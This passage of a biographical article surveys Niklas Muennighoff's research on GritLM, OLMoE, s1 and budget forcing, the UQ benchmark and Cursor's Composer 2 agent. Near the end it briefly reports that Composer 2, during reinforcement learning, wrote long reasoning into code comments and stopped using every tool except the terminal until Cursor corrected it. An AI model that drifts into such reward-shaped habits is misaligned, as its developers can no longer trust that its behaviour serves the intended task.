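L_write is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token of a correct answer. L_embed uses matched pairs, as SGPT's fine-tuning did. For a query q and its document d, it is

L_embed = −log( exp(τ · s(q, d)) / Σ exp(τ · s(q, d′)) )

Here, s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a scaling constant, and the sum covers all documents d′ in the batch. The team started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave the embedding loss more weight at first because the model could already predict text well. Each step used 2,048 embedding examples and 256 writing examples, so training took more computation than it would have for either task alone.

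To see whether the two jobs interfere with each other, the team also trained a version for each job separately.

| Model | Embedding (MTEB average) | Writing (average of six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to embed, 7B | 66.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained only to write, 7B | 41.2 | 55.2 |
| GritLM 7B | 66.8 | 55.5 |
| GritLM 8x7B | 65.7 | 65.7 |

GritLM 7B performed as well at both embedding and generating text as versions trained for only one of these tasks. Its MTEB score was the highest of any open model at the time, though only 0.2 points above E5 Mistral, whose training data the team had adapted. The larger version, built on the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral, did worse at embedding, probably because limited compute restricted the team to 256 embedding examples per step.

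GritLM 7B's reported lead over Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size, depends on one of six tests. The paper gives average scores of 55.5 for GritLM and 46.4 for Llama, but the team gave Llama a zero on that test because this version was not a chat model. On the other five, Llama averages 55.7 and GritLM 51.6. The chat version of Llama 2 70B averaged 57.0 across all six. GritLM did beat the other models of its own size.

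Having one model also saves time when it answers from long documents. Normally the embedding model processes every document in advance, and the writing model processes the retrieved one again for each question. GritLM can save its internal calculations for each document and load them when it writes. With a 4,000-token document, this cut the time for a short answer from 14.2 to 5.3 seconds (63%) on an ordinary processor, and from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds (31%) on a graphics processor, which most such systems would use. With only 250 tokens to reuse, the saving was negligible.

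The main drawback is storage. The saved calculations for 2.7 million documents filled 30 terabytes, about 700 times the 43 gigabytes needed for an ordinary index and the text itself. GritLM answered 33.4% of the test questions correctly with saved documents, compared with 30.5% with ordinary retrieval and 21.0% with no documents. Reusing the calculations for the question instead lowered the score to 25.5%, and reusing both left it close to the result with no documents. Muennighoff and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the model not having learned to write from calculations made in embedding mode. They suggested further fine-tuning as a remedy but did not test it.

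### OLMoE: a cheap model with open training records

Muennighoff's largest project in these years was OLMoE, a language model from Ai2. Knight-Hennessy Scholars credits him with leading 23 researchers at the institute. The paper has 23 co-authors, but two of them, Kiela and Amanpreet Singh, were at Contextual AI. The company announced the model on its own site on 4 September 2024, as its *Our Research* records.

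OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas an ordinary, or dense, language model uses all of them. Each layer has 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. The model has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. It therefore takes about as much computation to run as a dense model with 1 billion parameters, though it needs enough memory for all 6.9 billion.

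The team trained OLMoE on 5.1 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 epochs of a 4-trillion-token dataset. Muennighoff's work on repeated data supported training for more than one epoch. About 95% of the text came from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web collection from another project whose many authors included Muennighoff. Other developers had released mixture-of-experts models but had published little about how they made them. The OLMoE team released the weights, data, code and logs, plus a copy of the model saved every 5,000 training steps.

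They also published the experiments behind the design. In one, a mixture-of-experts model matched the final performance of a dense model with the same number of active parameters, using about a third of the tokens. It processed fewer tokens per second because it needed more memory, so training time fell by only about half.

In the OLMoE experiments, many small experts worked better than a few large ones. Going from 8 experts with 1 active to 32 with 4 active, at the same total size and compute, improved results on two tests by around 10%. Doubling the number to 64, with 8 active, added only 1 to 2%. The gains may come from flexibility, since a layer with 8 experts and 1 active has 8 possible combinations, while a layer with 64 experts and 8 active has more than 4 billion. DeepSeek's researchers had recommended keeping one expert always active to hold common knowledge, but this made OLMoE's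 results slightly worse.

Another common shortcut is to copy the layers of a finished dense model into a new mixture-of-experts model and continue training. Earlier research suggested that a model trained from scratch would need 120% of the dense model's training budget to catch up with one built this way. In the OLMoE test, the model trained from scratch needed only about 25%, so the shortcut was not worthwhile for a long training run. The dense model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, which may have made it hard to change.

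The router also needs a penalty for using the experts unequally. Without one, it initially sent every token in the first layer to the same expert, and most of the others stayed almost unused. The team varied one setting at a time and warned that some results might change in other set-ups.

After training, many experts had specialised. In one layer, an expert handled mostly religious words, another the names of countries and regions in Asia and the Middle East, and a third words for family members. Mixtral's experts specialised little by subject. The team suspected this was because Mixtral's developers had built it from copies of a dense model, which would have given all its experts the same starting point.

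The table compares OLMoE before fine-tuning with other models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1.3 | 32.1 | 67.5 |
| DCLM-1B | 1.4 | 48.5 | 75.1 |
| OLMoE | 1.3 | 54.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2, smallest version | 2.6 | 53.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts | 2.7 | 62.4 | 80.0 |
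| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 | 46.2 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 66.9 | 81.6 |

OLMoE was clearly the best of the models that need a similar amount of computation to run. For someone limited by memory rather than processing time, dense models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are a fairer comparison, and Llama 3.1, one of these, was well ahead of OLMoE. The fine-tuned chat version of OLMoE averaged 57.7 on seven tests, just above the 57.3 of Qwen's chat model, which has more than twice as many parameters. The developers had fine-tuned their models on different data, so such a small gap is weak evidence about the underlying designs.

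Ai2 replaced the original OLMoE within months. The new version, from January 2025, had the same architecture but better data in the last part of pretraining and a newer fine-tuning recipe. Before fine-tuning, it averaged only 1.6 points more than the original on ten tests. After fine-tuning, it averaged 49.8 on a different set of tests, compared with 39.8 for the original chat model, and scored 72.4 on school maths problems, compared with 47.4. Most of the improvement in the chat model therefore seems to have come from the fine-tuning. Ai2 has since developed larger models, and its Hugging Face page in July 2026 included the Olmo 3 family, with models of 32 billion parameters. OLMoE is now more useful for research into how such models learn than for deployment.

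### OLMo, Dolma, Aya and the awards

Muennighoff also contributed to several larger projects that other people led. Dirk Groeneveld was lead author of *OLMo* (2024), which describes the Ai2 language model that OLMoE built on. Ai2 wanted to give researchers a competitive model they could study in full, while companies were keeping the details of their best models secret. Luca Soldaini was lead author of the paper on Dolma, the 3-trillion-token text collection for training OLMo. The two Aya papers belong to a separate project on models that follow instructions in many languages. Shivalika Singh led the dataset paper, and Ahmet Üstün led the model paper.

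All four papers appeared in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, according to the dblp publication list. Knight-Hennessy Scholars says Muennighoff's research won Best Paper awards at ACL and at a workshop on artificial general intelligence at ICLR, a machine learning conference, but does not name the papers. If the ACL award was for one of these four, Muennighoff contributed to the winning paper but did not lead it. He led GritLM and OLMoE, which both appeared at the main ICLR conference in 2025.

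## Stanford and Cursor (2025 to 2026)

Muennighoff was at Stanford by January 2025, when *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) listed the university first among his three affiliations. The other two were Ai2 and Contextual AI, so his time at Stanford overlapped with his earlier work there. Affiliations on papers do not show whether someone is a doctoral student or a visiting researcher, and searches found no source for his PhD's starting date or supervisor.

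On 13 May 2025, Knight-Hennessy Scholars (2025) announced a cohort of 84 new scholars that includes Muennighoff. Its later page, *2025 cohort at a glance*, gives the number as 82. The scholarship provides up to three years of financial support (Stanford Electrical Engineering, 2025).

### s1: reasoning from a thousand examples

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. The o1 models did better when they reasoned for longer, an effect called test-time scaling. OpenAI did not publish its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with its R1 model. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The s1 team looked for the simplest way to achieve test-time scaling.

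Muennighoff co-led the project equally with Zitong Yang, Weijia Shi and Xiang Lisa Li. He and Yang started it and built its method for controlling reasoning length. Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer proposed training on only 1,000 examples.

The team first gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from a collection of mathematics problems, and the rest ranged from science olympiads to crossword puzzles. Two sets were new, one with 182 questions from Stanford's qualifying exams for statistics PhD students and the other with 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model generated the reasoning and solution for each question.

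For quality, the team dropped questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581. For difficulty, it then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve. That left 24,496. For variety, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort these by subject. A program then repeatedly picked a random subject and a question within it, with the odds weighted heavily toward questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length, until the set reached 1,000. The 1,000 include 384 questions that the team took from sources it trusted, without filtering them for difficulty or variety.

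A grading model judged 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The team kept the rest because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning, which a failed attempt can still show.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on this set took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors, or about 7 processor-hours. Training on all 59,029 examples took 394 processor-hours and gave similar scores. The 7-hour figure excludes most of what the result depended on, including Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen and Gemini's solutions to the full collection.

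The fine-tuned model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. The team controls the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker early, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To extend it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often checks its work. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

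The team tested the model on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics competition), 500 other competition problems (MATH500), and 198 PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
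| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 to 15. Budget forcing added two more. According to the paper's abstract, s1 beat o1-preview in competition mathematics by up to 27%, but this is a relative figure. On AIME it led by 12 percentage points, or three to four problems, and o1-preview was well ahead on science.

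### How much the method explains

Most of s1's ability arguably came from Qwen and Gemini, and Muennighoff and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated an existing ability. Their follow-up model, s1.1, released a week later, shows how much the solutions mattered. The team kept the same questions and training procedure but took the solutions from DeepSeek R1 instead of Gemini. Without budget forcing, s1.1 solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 8 for s1.

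The choice of questions mattered too, not just having good solutions from a stronger model. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, while training on 1,000 picked only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as Qwen's score before this training.

The case for adding "Wait" is weaker. With s1, it led to two more correct answers on the 2024 AIME and three more on the 2025 AIME. With s1.1, adding it once or twice changed neither AIME score, although the science score rose from 60.6% to 63.6%. The choice of word made little difference, as "Wait" beat "Hmm" and "Alternatively" by one AIME problem and tied with both on science. The team also reports that scores can change noticeably between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can alter a long chain of reasoning. A gain of one or two problems out of 30 could easily be noise.

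Longer reasoning was not always better. When the team kept generating answers until one fitted a length limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose. The team suspects that short answers tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. In another test, the team cut off its training examples at 4,096 tokens, which often removed the answer section. The resulting model used about 20,700 tokens per AIME problem and scored 30%, while a model trained on complete examples used about 7,000 and scored 50%.

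Budget forcing is more convincing as a way to control length. It kept the model within the token limit every time, while putting the limit in the prompt worked in only two of five runs because the model could not count its own tokens. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adopted budget forcing for this reason, to control reasoning length in a study across languages. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) used it as the main comparison for a new method of extending reasoning.

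The team had warned that the gains from extending the model's reasoning levelled off once the software had blocked the marker six times, and that blocking it too often could trap the model in repetitive loops. The team suggested that models trained with reinforcement learning might make better use of extra reasoning. The effect can be much larger in other models. OpenAI's o3-mini, released around the same time as s1, scored 42.1% on the 2025 AIME at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one.

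By late 2026, leading models normally reason at length, and developers mostly teach them to do so through reinforcement learning. The general idea behind s1 has therefore lasted much better than the "Wait" technique. The paper's other lasting result is that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can bring out considerable reasoning in a model that is already strong.

### UQ: questions without known answers

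As models got better at reasoning, many tests soon became too easy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the best score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of the test's release. Test writers can respond with more contrived questions, but those have less to do with what people want to know. *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) proposed testing models on questions that people had asked but nobody had answered. Muennighoff led the project jointly with Fan Nie and Ken Ziyu Liu.

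The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The team started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Simple rules kept only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes to show that people cared about them. This removed nearly 99% of the questions. GPT-4o attempted the remaining 33,916, and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether each question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. o4-mini also estimated how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right and how likely experts were to solve the question. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500. They cover mathematics, physics, programming, history and science fiction, where a typical task is to identify a book from a half-remembered plot.

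The team acknowledges that a question with no answer on Stack Exchange may have one elsewhere. This matters more for a request to identify a forgotten novel than for an open problem in mathematics. Finding the novel would help the person who asked, but it tests searching more than original reasoning.

Marking the answers is the harder problem, because there is no answer key. The team relied on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It tested this on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have known answers, and found that as models got stronger, they improved faster at checking than at answering. UQ therefore first uses language models to check an answer's facts and logic, and whether it fits the question. The models can repeat a check several times, and the system can require a majority or all of the verdicts to be favourable. Answers that pass go to a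 public website, where experts can review them.

In August 2025, the best model's answers to 15% of the questions passed the screen, and people had confirmed that some of these answers were correct. The screen is meant to remove wrong answers, but the team warns that it is often mistaken, so the share of questions answered correctly could be much lower than 15%. The team used only 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers to check that the screening carried over to questions from that site.

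Nie and colleagues designed UQ to change over time. When someone solves a question, the team can replace it with another from the thousands left over and post confirmed answers back to Stack Exchange where the site's rules allow. The 15% applies only to the models of August 2025, and models have improved too much since then for it to indicate how current ones would perform.

### Composer 2

Muennighoff's next known role was at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. He already had some experience with software agents, models that use tools to carry out programming tasks in many steps. CSAuthors lists him as a co-author of papers on OpenHands, an open platform for such agents, and SWE-bench Multimodal, a test for them.

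The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a model that works as an agent inside the Cursor editor. Muennighoff is one of more than 50 authors, and the byline is "Cursor Research Team", so it is hard to tell from the credit what he contributed.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first pretrained the model further on a large dataset that was mostly code. To test whether this helped, it gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also got higher rewards after reinforcement learning.

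Cursor then trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real use of the editor. In each task, the model received a request and a working copy of a codebase, where it could search, edit files and run commands. During training, the model sometimes wrote long passages of reasoning into code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal, and Cursor had to correct these behaviors.

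Composer 2 also learns how long to work on a task, which budget forcing had imposed from outside. Cursor's reward includes a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty keeps growing with effort, but more and more slowly. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from 0 to 3 units of effort costs as much as going from 3 to 8. Extra steps therefore count heavily on an easy task, where the model should finish quickly, and much less on a long one.

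Cursor found that both Composer 2's average result and its best result from several attempts improved during training. This suggests that the model learned to solve additional problems, at least within the number of attempts that Cursor measured. By contrast, some researchers think reinforcement learning makes a model choose its best known solution more reliably, without adding to the problems it can solve in several tries. Their view is similar to the s1 team's idea that training mainly activates abilities a model already has.

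The three headline scores were 61.3 on CursorBench, 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, based on its engineers' work. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. The tasks are private, so they are unlikely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders cannot check the score. The test may also favor Cursor's model because it is based on the company's own work. The other two tests are public, though Cursor ran them in its own software. It described those results as comparable to the best systems of the time, but that comparison is out of date by late 2026.

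### Present role and stated aims

An online profile of Muennighoff captured in June 2026 lists both Stanford and Cursor. On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, a process that began in April with a partnership to speed up Cursor's model training. Cursor said it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of graphics processors, and described Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early product of the joint work. The announcement does not mention Muennighoff, and no later source was found confirming that he still works at Cursor.

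According to Knight-Hennessy Scholars, he aims to contribute to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, that could one day help cure human diseases. Searches under his name found no personal statement on AI risk or governance, although they did not target that subject. The closest material found is in his papers on openness and data. The s1 paper argues that secrecy around reasoning models such as o1 holds back research, and presents open work as a benefit to society. He also co-authored several studies of the licensing and origins of AI training data, including *Consent in Crisis* (2024), on the shrinking supply of web data that AI developers may freely use.
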